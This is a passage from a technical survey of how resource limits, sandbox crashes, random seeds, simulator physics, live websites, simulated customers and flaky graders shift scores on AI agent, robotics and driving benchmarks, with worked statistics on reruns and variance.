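| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

The 95% interval for each score is about four points either way, so the smallest gains could be chance. The larger gains changed the ranking, moving GPT-5.2 from ninth place to fifth. Two of the weakest models gained almost nothing, perhaps because they could not solve the difficult tasks even with unlimited time. The limits therefore hid part of the gap between strong and weak models. Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.0 by 32 points with limits and 41 without.

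This experiment removed both limits together, but there is some evidence that time mattered more than memory. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the gains to a few tasks that repeatedly timed out, including gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired these two tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1, they only added memory, and the pass rates barely rose (from 15% to 18% and from 8% to 10%).

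Buchanan and colleagues also tested the effect of time limits alone. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs had hit the time limit, from 18% for agents in Gemini CLI to 68% for those in Claude Code. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when they extended the limits up to 32-fold. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex CLI's advantage at the standard limits therefore came mainly from making the models faster, rather than better at solving the tasks.

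Time limits partly measure an agent's speed, which matters to many users, but they also count delays unrelated to the agent. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs that slow responses and repeated requests to the model's servers used up the time available for solving a task. Packages also took longer to download when one machine ran several tasks at once, because the tasks shared its network connection.

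A small delay can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a task has a 15-minute limit, and the agent needs 40 responses from the model and four minutes of computing. If each response takes 15 seconds, the agent finishes in 14 minutes. If each takes 17 seconds, it needs 15 minutes and 20 seconds, which exceeds the limit. An agent that usually finishes in five minutes would pass either way, so the same server slowdown can lower some agents' scores more than others'.

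When the time limit is generous, it has little effect on scores. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which scores work from 0 to 100, allows five hours per run, and only 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 points, while the others averaged 33.2. Even if extra time had raised the interrupted runs to the others' average, the overall mean would have risen by only about half a point. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, allows only 90 minutes for tasks much longer than those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and acknowledges that its rankings partly measure how efficiently agents use their time.

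### Sandbox failures

Some runs end because the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works, fails for reasons other than its resource limits. *TerminalWorld* reports harness or container errors in 2.5% to 5.5% of runs, depending on the model. Buchanan and colleagues found that crashed sandboxes, interrupted model services, failed logins and similar problems affected about 27% of their original runs. They excluded these runs when they analysed why agents failed. If such problems affected 27% of an agent's runs and it passed 70% of the rest, counting the affected runs as failures would lower its score from 70% to 51%. How a benchmark counts these runs can therefore change scores more than the memory settings did.

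Some of these failures recur whenever a particular agent runs in a particular container. Z.ai found that a missing package of system utilities crashed Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On another task, the software build detected all the host machine's processor cores, started too many jobs at once and ran out of memory. Fixing such problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, before Z.ai changed any task instructions.

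More time or another attempt doesn't always help. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the tests for the same five tasks from an older version of Terminal-Bench timed out under every condition, and still timed out when given an hour.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues required memory, processor and time limits to be at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This ensures that the reference solution can run, but another correct approach may exceed the limits. For example, an agent that installs a large package could fail a task that the reference solution passes with a few lines of code.

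Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, bases its limits on what agents use. Its developers followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. This led to fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models refused a task or exceeded the maximum response length, so larger containers would not prevent them.

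A limit that is loose for most models can be too tight for another. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, versus 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the eight-hour limit. Terminal-Bench may therefore have to recalibrate its limits as agents change. It now treats any change to agents' resources as a new major version, which requires developers to run their agents again. A change to the grader requires only regrading.

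With an eight-hour limit, an agent that takes seven hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. That makes the pass rate a better measure of whether an agent can solve a task, but evaluators need to report time and cost separately. The effect of the new limits on scores is hard to isolate because version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others.

### Separating the agent's variation from the environment's

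Raising or lowering limits reveals how far the average score moves, but not how much of the variation between identical runs comes from the environment. An evaluator could measure that with four steps:

1. Run the agent 20 times on one task and one machine. The spread of verdicts includes every source of variation.
2. Replay the recorded actions from each of the 20 trajectories ten times in fresh copies of the environment. The actions are now fixed, so changes in the verdict must come from the environment or the grader.
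3. Grade each original final state ten times to find the grader's part of that variation.
4. Repeat the experiment with less memory, fewer cores or a slower network to measure how the machine changes the average and the spread.

Let *Y* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let *A* be the agent's actions. The variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y\mid A)\right]+\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]\right)$$

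The left term of the sum is the variation that remains when the actions are fixed, and the right term is the variation between different sets of actions. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same identity to study systems that improve their own agents. There, *A* is the agent that the system produces, and the split separates noise in testing an agent from differences between agents.

Suppose 60% of an agent's trajectories contain a correct solution, but random crashes make each of these fail in 5% of its replays. The remaining trajectories always fail. The agent passes 57% of its runs, and the total variance in pass/fail results is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. The environment contributes 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.029, or about 12% of the total. Differences in the agent's choices account for the other 88%.

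Replay misses the environment's indirect effects. If a download fails in a live run, the agent may switch to another package and then make a mistake. A replay can't include that response because it repeats the recorded commands regardless of what the environment returns. To capture it, an evaluator could run the live agent several times with repeatable model output and the same seed, so that the first difference between two runs has to come from the environment. However, this method can overstate the environment's effect. A different timestamp in a command's output could lead the agent to act differently, and the evaluator would attribute everything that followed to the environment.

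How useful replay is also depends on which trajectories the evaluator keeps. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which replays coding agents' actions to train them, uses a filter that checks whether three reruns are consistent. The filter makes sense for training, but in this experiment it would remove the variation the evaluator wants to measure.

In *DSLE* (2026), a test environment built on the game Dark Souls, researchers loaded the same saved game ten times and sent the same sequence of attacks and movements each time. The health of the player and the opponent began to differ between runs at step 12, and the fights lasted from 134 to 200 steps. Because no agent was choosing the actions, the game itself caused all the variation.

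Other studies use parts of this design. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) restores a coding agent's trajectory up to a chosen step and lets the agent continue from there many times. Repeating this at several steps shows when the chance of success rises or falls. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) tests game-playing agents several times on every combination of training seed and map, then measures how much variation comes from the seed and how much from the map. It found that evaluation noise caused most of the variation in one common measure of whether an agent had learned a skill. An evaluator could treat machines like maps and test every agent on every machine. This would also show whether a particular machine favours a particular agent.

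### Large differences from the same starting point

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks across 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-management systems, which the agents used through a web browser. Before each run, the harness restores the applications to the same saved state, including software versions and data. The score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passes.

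On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 in three runs. On another, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but variation was common across the benchmark. For four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by roughly eight points over a single attempt.

They conclude that the differences on the grievance task cannot come from randomness in the environment, because every run started from the same state. That doesn't follow, since the ten fights in Dark Souls also started from the same state. Business software is much more predictable than a video game fight, but pages can still load slowly and background jobs can finish in a different order. The benchmark also uses judge models for some checkpoints, and their verdicts may vary.

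The agent's own choices are still the more likely explanation for the difference. Shi and colleagues describe how an agent may spend 50 steps on an unfamiliar form in one run and have too few left for the rest of the task. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a typical pair of runs diverged before the environment returned anything. Replaying the clicks from the run that scored 0.68 would test this explanation directly. If every replay scored 0.68, the environment and the judge models would be unlikely causes of the difference. If some replays scored 0, that would suggest a fault in the applications or the grader.

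## How much seeds, simulators and live websites change scores

SaaS-Bench starts every run with its business applications in the same state, but many environments vary between runs. A different seed can produce a different scene, a physics engine can calculate a collision slightly differently, a website's layout can change, or a simulated customer can reword a request.

### Seeds in reinforcement learning

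Researchers had this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward, before language-model agents existed. The seed sets the starting values of the program's neural network and the random actions it tries. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different programs, and one may perform much better than the other.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed significantly on a standard statistical test (*p* = 0.0016).

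The experiment shows that a researcher with five runs of each algorithm, a common number at the time, could have reported an improvement that did not exist. It doesn't show how often such a false difference would occur, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce groups with very different results by chance.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. An algorithm called OTR had a higher published score than one called DER, with both scores based on five runs, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be better.

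Researchers usually summarised the 26 games by the median score, which depends only on the two games in the middle. To test the median, Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, it averages about 65 of the 130 results. The paper also recommends reporting a bootstrap interval. To calculate it, the evaluator draws five runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. With only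 three runs per game, this interval is too narrow.

Another algorithm, CURL, appeared to beat DER partly because CURL's developers had reported the best score reached during training, while DER's had reported the score at the end. More seeds would not have corrected this difference. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

### What carries over to language-model agents

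In reinforcement learning, changing the seed usually means training a new agent, whereas in a test of a language model it only changes which tokens the server draws. The 1.5-point spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured therefore comes from repeated tests of one trained model, and doesn't measure how much the score would change if a developer retrained the model with another seed. The effect of retraining matters to someone comparing training methods, but not to someone choosing between two finished models.

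The advice about intervals and numbers of runs applies directly to language-model agents, as does a warning that scores can depend on the software used. When Henderson and colleagues ran implementations of one algorithm from three codebases, the average rewards on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. A language-model agent's score can similarly depend on its scaffold, as the large gap between Devstral-2's scores in two scaffolds showed.

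*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates variation between training seeds from variation between repeated tests on a real robot arm. The researchers trained models with different seeds and tested some of them twice from the same ten starting positions. In the ten pairs of tests with at least one success, the second attempt succeeded after 39 of 56 successes and 23 of 44 failures. So 40 of 100 results changed with the same model and starting position. If the position had made no difference, about 49 would have changed. No training seed was consistently better than the others, but with this much noise in the tests, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

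### Seeds that do not fix the scene

Robot benchmarks also use seeds to set up each test, such as where the objects lie. Testing two robot models on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise, as it does with coding tasks. Suppose half of all scenes are easy and half are hard, and both models pass every easy scene and fail every hard one. Their scores are identical if they run on the same 100 scenes, but if each model gets its own random 100, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

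Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven robot benchmarks in *Faster and Better?* and found that the same seed often failed to produce the same scene. In RoboTwin, the seed did not control which instruction the robot received, and the positions of surrounding objects could depend on how many tests had already run. VLABench never passed the seed to the program that builds the scene. LIBERO did not fix the version of its physics engine, so an update could change the images the robot model receives. In some RoboCasa tasks, a saved success could be graded as a failure when reloaded, because the grader still used target positions from another scene.

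A robot model's own randomness can change its score even when the scene is fixed. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) held the scenes constant and found that random sampling inside one model still moved its average success rate by 2–3%. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a simulated test in which repeated runs are identical if the model always picks its most likely output, so only new starting positions can make the estimate of its score more precise.

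### Driving simulators

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated 1,000 random driving tests for each set-up (100 for Transfuser, which is slow) and ran each test ten times. They used two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. Most set-ups had four requirements: staying in lane, keeping clear of other vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination. The last column of the table gives the share of tests whose verdict on the least stable requirement changed between runs.

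| Simulator | Driving system | Tests that changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, in a town with traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, alone on a one-lane road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver. The town had junctions, other vehicles and fixed objects, which give small differences more chances to grow. On the lane requirement alone, 67% of the tests in town changed verdict, compared with 1% on the empty road.

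The overall score can be stable even when these percentages are high and a single verdict on one test is unreliable. A test that fails only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of both passing and failing within ten runs. Even if each of the 744 unstable tests in the BeamNG town had a 50% chance of passing, the pass rate over 1,000 independent tests would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

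Someone looking for dangerous situations needs to know the result of each individual test. Amini and colleagues ran each test of the driving system Pylot once and found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. When they ran each test ten times, they found 66.

Discarding strange-looking runs would not solve the problem. Two of the researchers watched all the repeats of 40 flaky tests and found only one test with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In most of the others, the car behaved plausibly but inconsistently, for example hitting another vehicle in some runs and avoiding it in the rest.

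In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) repeated each of 128 scenarios from CARLA's official benchmark ten times. The number of traffic violations varied between runs in 40 of them (31%). In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, got stuck, crashed, or got stuck and then crashed several times.

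In the least stable scenario, the variation came from the grader. A bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision sensor counted between zero and five collisions, depending on the run.

The same researchers found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, where the recorded paths of all the vehicles were identical. They had to reset the environment fully before each scenario, which the recommended procedure did not do. The tests in the two simulators used different driving systems and scenarios, so comparing them doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, but the MetaDrive result shows that variation is avoidable in at least some driving tests.

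### Timing, load and collisions

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine that moves the world forward in small time steps. Many games make each step as long as the previous image took to draw, so the result can depend on how busy the computer is. For example, if a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its correct stopping distance is 40 metres. If the engine updates the car's position before its speed, the simulated distance is 40.5 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 41 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. That difference could turn a near miss into a collision.

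Fixing the step length prevents this error, but other variation remains. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran each of six CARLA scenes 1,000 times, with a fixed step and set routes for the vehicles and pedestrians. They measured how much positions differed between runs, but did not measure pass or fail verdicts.

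| Scene | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

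Collisions had the largest effect on variation. About five seconds after a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a second vehicle that had not been involved also began to deviate. Processor load also affected the variation. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a busy computer but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the order in which the computer ran its tasks was part of the cause. The researchers recommend keeping the load at or below 75% and ending each test at the first collision.

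Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs of the scene were virtually identical and the other three deviated by more than 10 cm. At that rate, there is about a three in four chance that 100 runs would show no such deviation.

The causes of the flaky results in the study by Amini and colleagues are less certain. They fixed the seeds they could control and found that the neural networks gave the same output for the same input. They suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving system, random noise that the simulators add to camera images, and the physics calculations, but they did not test these separately. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics, image rendering and parallel processing as possible causes.

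Rendering may also explain a failed attempt to reproduce robot scores. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a robot model with its published seeds and the benchmark's official installation script. On three tasks, the new results differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The researchers suspect small changes in lighting and shadows, but chance or different hardware could also have contributed.

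*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test on several simulators and trusting the verdicts on which they agree. This should filter out many results caused by chance timing, but it would also filter out real failures that only the more realistic simulator can reproduce.

### A physics engine that threw objects away

A simulator can also be repeatable but wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboTwin task in which a robot puts a can in a basket. In one run, the robot placed the can correctly and let go. The can then shot out of the basket at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

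The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. When PhysX measures the distance between two shapes, it treats triangles below a certain size as having no area, and some pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that threshold. PhysX then calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by 21.5 mm when they were not touching, and it corrected the false overlap within a single step of 4 milliseconds. Moving them that far apart in that time takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, which is more than enough to throw a can out of a basket.

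On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures by the robot model LingBot-VA included this kind of fault. RoboTwin's own scripted robot, which knows exactly where every object is, failed in the same way. Of its 22 failed demonstrations on the can task, 16 included an ejected object, and 13 succeeded once the researchers limited how fast PhysX could push objects apart.

Some of the 40 failures might have happened even without the fault. Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of scoring LingBot-VA and a second model, HyVLA, on the five tasks.

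| Scoring method | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reports it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay the affected runs with the speed limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave out the affected runs | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run the model again with the speed limit | 87.1% | 78.4% |

HyVLA leads under the first two methods and LingBot-VA under the other two. Each method has a weakness. A replay repeats the robot's old actions even if the can is now somewhere else. Leaving out the affected runs is fair only if they were as hard as the rest. The speed limit interfered with some tasks, and LingBot-VA's success rate on one of them fell from 87.5% to 50%.

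Using the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX avoids these problems. With it, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before, and no objects flew out. Five models also ranked in the same order in the repaired simulator as on a real robot.

The false contact recurs identically when the researchers replay a run, so rerunning the same actions would give the same wrong verdict. Averaging over new scenes would not remove the error either, because the fault mostly turns successes into failures.

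### Live websites and desktop software

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer. Some of its 369 tasks involve public websites, which their owners can change at any time. Zhu and colleagues, who drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. In one case, the grader looked for a page element called "search-date", which the site's developers had removed, so it rejected correct work.

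Because 13 Chrome tasks were broken, a perfect agent could have scored at most 72% on the Chrome tasks. Those 13 tasks could lower an agent's score on the whole benchmark by up to 3.5 points.

Besides drift, Ding and Wang mention that live websites can affect scores through personalised pages, limits on how often a visitor may make requests, defences against bots, and A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors. A/B tests can make repeated runs look more consistent than they should. Suppose a shop shows half its visitors a new checkout page, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the old page and 40% with the new one. If the evaluator's browser keeps its cookies, it may get the same version in every run. The evaluator will then measure a success rate of about 80% or about 40%, however many runs they do, although the average for new visitors is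 60%.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by running their own copy of a website, as WebArena does with a shop, a discussion forum and several other sites. The pages then stay the same until the evaluator updates them, although the evaluator still has to reset the sites between tasks. Stable pages do not make an agent consistent, as the results from SaaS-Bench showed.

A frozen copy may also be easier than the real site, because it usually has no bot defences or unexpected pop-ups. To separate that difference from drift, an evaluator could test the same agent on the live site and the copy, then repeat both tests six months later. Suppose the score falls from 60% to 48% on the live site and from 62% to 60% on the copy. The initial scores suggest that the copy was about two points easier. Changes to the site can't explain the two-point fall on the copy, so they probably account for about ten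 of the twelve points lost on the live site. Each test needs enough runs to distinguish differences of this size from chance.

### Simulated customers

The simulated customer in benchmarks such as τ-bench adds a second source of randomness to each conversation. If the customer gives an order number in the first message, the agent may find the right record immediately. Otherwise, the agent has to ask or search, and every later message can differ.

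The effects of random wording average out over many runs, but those of the customer model, its language and the documents around it do not. Chen measured some of these effects using corrected verdicts, because the harness had misread the τ-bench grader. The experiment recorded how often an agent's trajectory collapsed, meaning that the agent stopped making progress. A second language model, which was not given the hypothesis, gave the same classification in 98% of the cases it judged.

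The agent in τ-bench reads the shop's policy, the descriptions of its tools and the error messages that the tools return. Chen translated one of these at a time into Chinese and ran 1,080 conversations with each of the three versions. Chen then compared the results with two earlier sets of runs, one with everything in English and one with everything in Chinese.

| Documents in Chinese | Runs that collapsed | Change in success rate |
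|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | |
| Error messages | 4.5% | +5.2 points |
| Policy | 2.6% | +5.1 points |
| Tool descriptions | 0.6% | +9.6 points |
| All three | 1.8% | +5.6 points |

Translating only the tool descriptions from English into Chinese raised the success rate by almost ten points on the same tasks and database. When Chen padded the Chinese documents to the length of the English ones, the share of collapsed runs changed by only half a point, so shorter text does not seem to be the reason. A change in the model over time is harder to rule out, because the English runs were done earlier and the company serving the model did not offer fixed versions.

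A separate test switched the simulated customer's language from English to Chinese. The share of collapsed runs rose from 6.5% to 13.2% on the shop tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% on the airline tasks. Both differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance. An evaluator who tested only one domain could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The customer's language had no clear effect on the overall success rate in either domain, so a leaderboard that reported only success would not have shown the change.

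These results concern one agent, and Chen does not know what caused them. They still give evaluators a reason to use several customer models, as Chen did with six, and to report the scores for each model separately. Averaging over six models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but the average still covers only the kinds of customer that those models can play. A new version of a customer model can also shift every agent's score, so evaluators who want to compare results over time need a version that will not change.

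When a language model simulates a tool, its responses can contradict each other. For example, a simulated stock-checking tool may report three items in one reply and five in the next, even though the stock hasn't changed. Saving each response and returning it for identical requests prevents this, but if the first response was wrong, the agent will get the same wrong answer every time.

### Averaging, freezing and repairing

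More runs average out a source of variation only if it varies between those runs. For example, a hundred runs with the same model simulating the customer average out differences in its wording, but not the effect of choosing that model. The table shows what repetition can do for each source of variation and what else the evaluator needs.

| Source of variation | Effect of more runs | What else is needed |
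|---|---|---|
| Random choices by the agent | Average out | Independent runs |
| Training seeds | Average out only over newly trained models | Several training runs |
| Timing in a driving simulator | Averages out in the overall score | Low processor load, and an end to the test at the first collision |
| False contacts in PhysX | Remain | A repaired engine |
| Changes to live websites | Remain | A frozen copy, or regular checks of every task |
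| Wording of a simulated customer | Averages out | A fixed version of the customer model |
| Choice of customer model or language | Averages out only over several choices | Separate scores for each choice |

Freezing an environment preserves its faults. A frozen copy of RoboTwin would still throw the can out of the basket, and a grader that looked for an element missing from a web page would still fail correct work on a frozen copy of the site. Evaluators therefore need to check that the reference solution passes before they freeze anything. Even that check can mislead in RoboTwin, because the benchmark skips any scene in which its scripted robot fails. It skipped 22 scenes of the can task, and in 16 of them the physics engine had thrown out an object.

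## Whether reruns and other detectors can find flaky tasks

A reference solution that passes once may fail the next time, so one successful check doesn't prove that a task's grader is reliable. Software tests have the same problem. Rasheed and colleagues reviewed literature going back to 1994 that describes dozens of tools for detecting flaky tests. Some tools only analyze the test code, but most run the tests, often repeatedly and changing something between runs to make a failure more likely.

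### How many reruns it takes

Suppose a test should pass but fails at random with probability *q*, and the runs are independent. It passes any one run with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that it passes all *n* reruns and escapes detection is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

| Reruns | Chance of missing a test with *q* = 0.1 | Chance of missing a test with *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
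| 20 | 12% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

A 95% chance of catching the test takes 29 reruns if *q* is 0.1, and 2,995 if *q* is 0.001.

Companies usually wait for a test to fail and then rerun it, which takes much less computing. A single pass among the reruns shows that the test is flaky. If each rerun fails with probability *q*, the chance of missing a flaky test after *n* reruns is *q*^*n*. When *q* is 0.1, one rerun exposes the test 90% of the time and three reruns expose it 99.9% of the time. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) reports that the software company SAP follows this approach with its database HANA and repeats each failing test three times.

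Even this approach is expensive for a large company. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites 500 hours of computing per day for reruns at SAP, counting only those that check changes before they enter HANA's main branch. *Shake It!* reports that Google spends 2% to 16% of its testing budget on reruns.

The cost is high because a large set of tests almost always contains a flaky failure. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) found that 99% of HANA test runs before a merge had at least one. Runs of 800 independent tests would reach that rate if each test had a 0.6% chance of a flaky failure.

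The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark task that passes only if all its tests pass. If a task has 100 independent tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the grader rejects a correct solution 9.5% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the task's overall verdict changes, which they can measure by rerunning the whole grader.

### Tests that 10,000 reruns missed

For *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the full test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, using more than five years of computing time. They rebooted the machine after every run to keep the runs separate. Of 22,245 tests, 811 (3.6%) passed in some runs and failed in others. They estimate that 10 reruns would have found 26% of these flaky tests, 100 reruns 45%, and 1,000 reruns 67%.

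They still missed flaky tests that other researchers had found in the same project versions. They reproduced only 10 of the 20 flaky tests reported by an earlier detection tool, DeFlaker, and 28 of the 70 comparable ones reported by another tool, iDFlakies. The iDFlakies logs confirmed that the other 42 were flaky.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain most of these misses. A test that fails once in 2,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of passing 10,000 times in a row. The tests probably failed more often on the other researchers' machines, just as the tests Silva and colleagues studied failed more often with less memory or processor time. More reruns on one machine won't find a failure that occurs only on another.

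*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), which also used 10,000 runs, warns that this many runs may miss some rare flaky tests. It calculates how many reruns are needed from the lower end of a Wilson interval for the failure rate. For a test that failed once in 10,000 runs, the 95% interval starts at about 0.0018%. At that rate, a developer would need about 170,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another failure, compared with about 30,000 at the observed rate of 0.01%.

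Most benchmarks don't need to find such rare failures. If every task rejected correct work once in 1,000 runs, an agent's average score would fall by at most 0.1 points. If every task rejected it once in ten runs, the score could fall by up to ten points, but 29 reruns would find about 95% of such tasks. Rarer failures matter mainly to evaluators who measure very high reliability or use pass^k with a large *k*.

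Ding and colleagues graded 1,929 patches three times with four processor cores and found two with mixed verdicts. By the same formula, three runs would miss most rare failures. Even if 70 of the patches each failed one run in a hundred, the experiment would expose only about two of them on average. But those 70 patches would cause an average of fewer than one wrong verdict each time the harness graded the whole set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that random grader failures add little to the score's variation, but weak evidence about how many tasks are slightly flaky.

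Measuring the overall failure rate takes far fewer reruns than finding every flaky task. Grading 500 reference solutions five times each gives 2,500 verdicts. If 25 are failures, the failure rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points if the failures are independent. The evaluator can report that rate alongside the scores, even without having identified every task responsible.

### Code coverage and test order

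DeFlaker looks for flaky tests by recording which code each test runs. If a test's result changes after an edit, but the test doesn't run any of the edited code, DeFlaker treats the test as flaky. For example, if a developer changes how a website splits a list into pages, and a login test that never runs that code starts to fail, DeFlaker can flag the login test without rerunning it.

The evidence on DeFlaker's accuracy is mixed. Alshammari and colleagues could reproduce the flakiness in only 10 of the 20 tests it had reported. DeFlaker's developers had not kept the logs, so nobody could check whether the other ten were false alarms or failures that depended on the machine.

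Coding benchmarks could use the same method for tests that check whether a patch has broken existing features. If such a test fails without executing any code the agent changed, the harness could flag the verdict for review. The method wouldn't work for tests of the fix itself, since those are supposed to run the changed code. It could also wrongly flag a real failure if the agent changed a package version or a settings file, which code coverage doesn't normally track.

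*iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) found flaky tests by running them in different orders. In one example, a test that checks the state of an object passes by itself but fails if an earlier test has started the object and left it running.

When a test fails in a new order, iDFlakies can rerun it in both the new order and the original. If it fails again in the new order and passes in the original, the tool classifies it as order-dependent. Otherwise, the tool classifies it as flaky for some other reason. Lam and colleagues searched 683 Java projects and found 422 flaky tests in 82 of them. Of these tests, 50.5% were order-dependent.

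In the parts of projects that had flaky tests, 2.7% of runs in the original order had a failure, compared with 50.0% of runs in reverse order. Random orders exposed 162 of the 184 order-dependent tests in the main group of projects, while reversal exposed 47, because the tool tried many random orders. One reversed run is therefore a quick way to check whether a problem exists, but random orders are better for finding individual tests.

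A benchmark usually runs a task's tests in a fixed order, so an order-dependent test may give the same result every time. It could still fail every time, even for a correct solution, if the grader runs only some of the project's test files and leaves out one that prepares data the test needs.

The order in which whole tasks run matters when they share a website, database or simulator. In RoboTwin, for example, the positions of objects could depend on how many tests had already run. An evaluator could check for this by grading all the reference solutions in the usual order and then in reverse. The check is less useful if every task starts in a fresh container.

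Putting the computer under stress can also expose failures. Shaker, one of the tools in the review by Rasheed and colleagues, loads the processor and memory while the tests run. If the extra load raised a test's failure rate from 0.001 to 0.1, 29 reruns would be about as likely to reveal a failure as 2,995 without it. But some of the failures might never happen under normal load, so an evaluator would have to confirm that they matter.

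### Estimating flakiness from past results

Facebook's engineers argue that all real tests are flaky to some extent, so a yes-or-no label is less useful than an estimate of how flaky each one is. Their *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a score that the company calculates from its ordinary test results, without extra runs.

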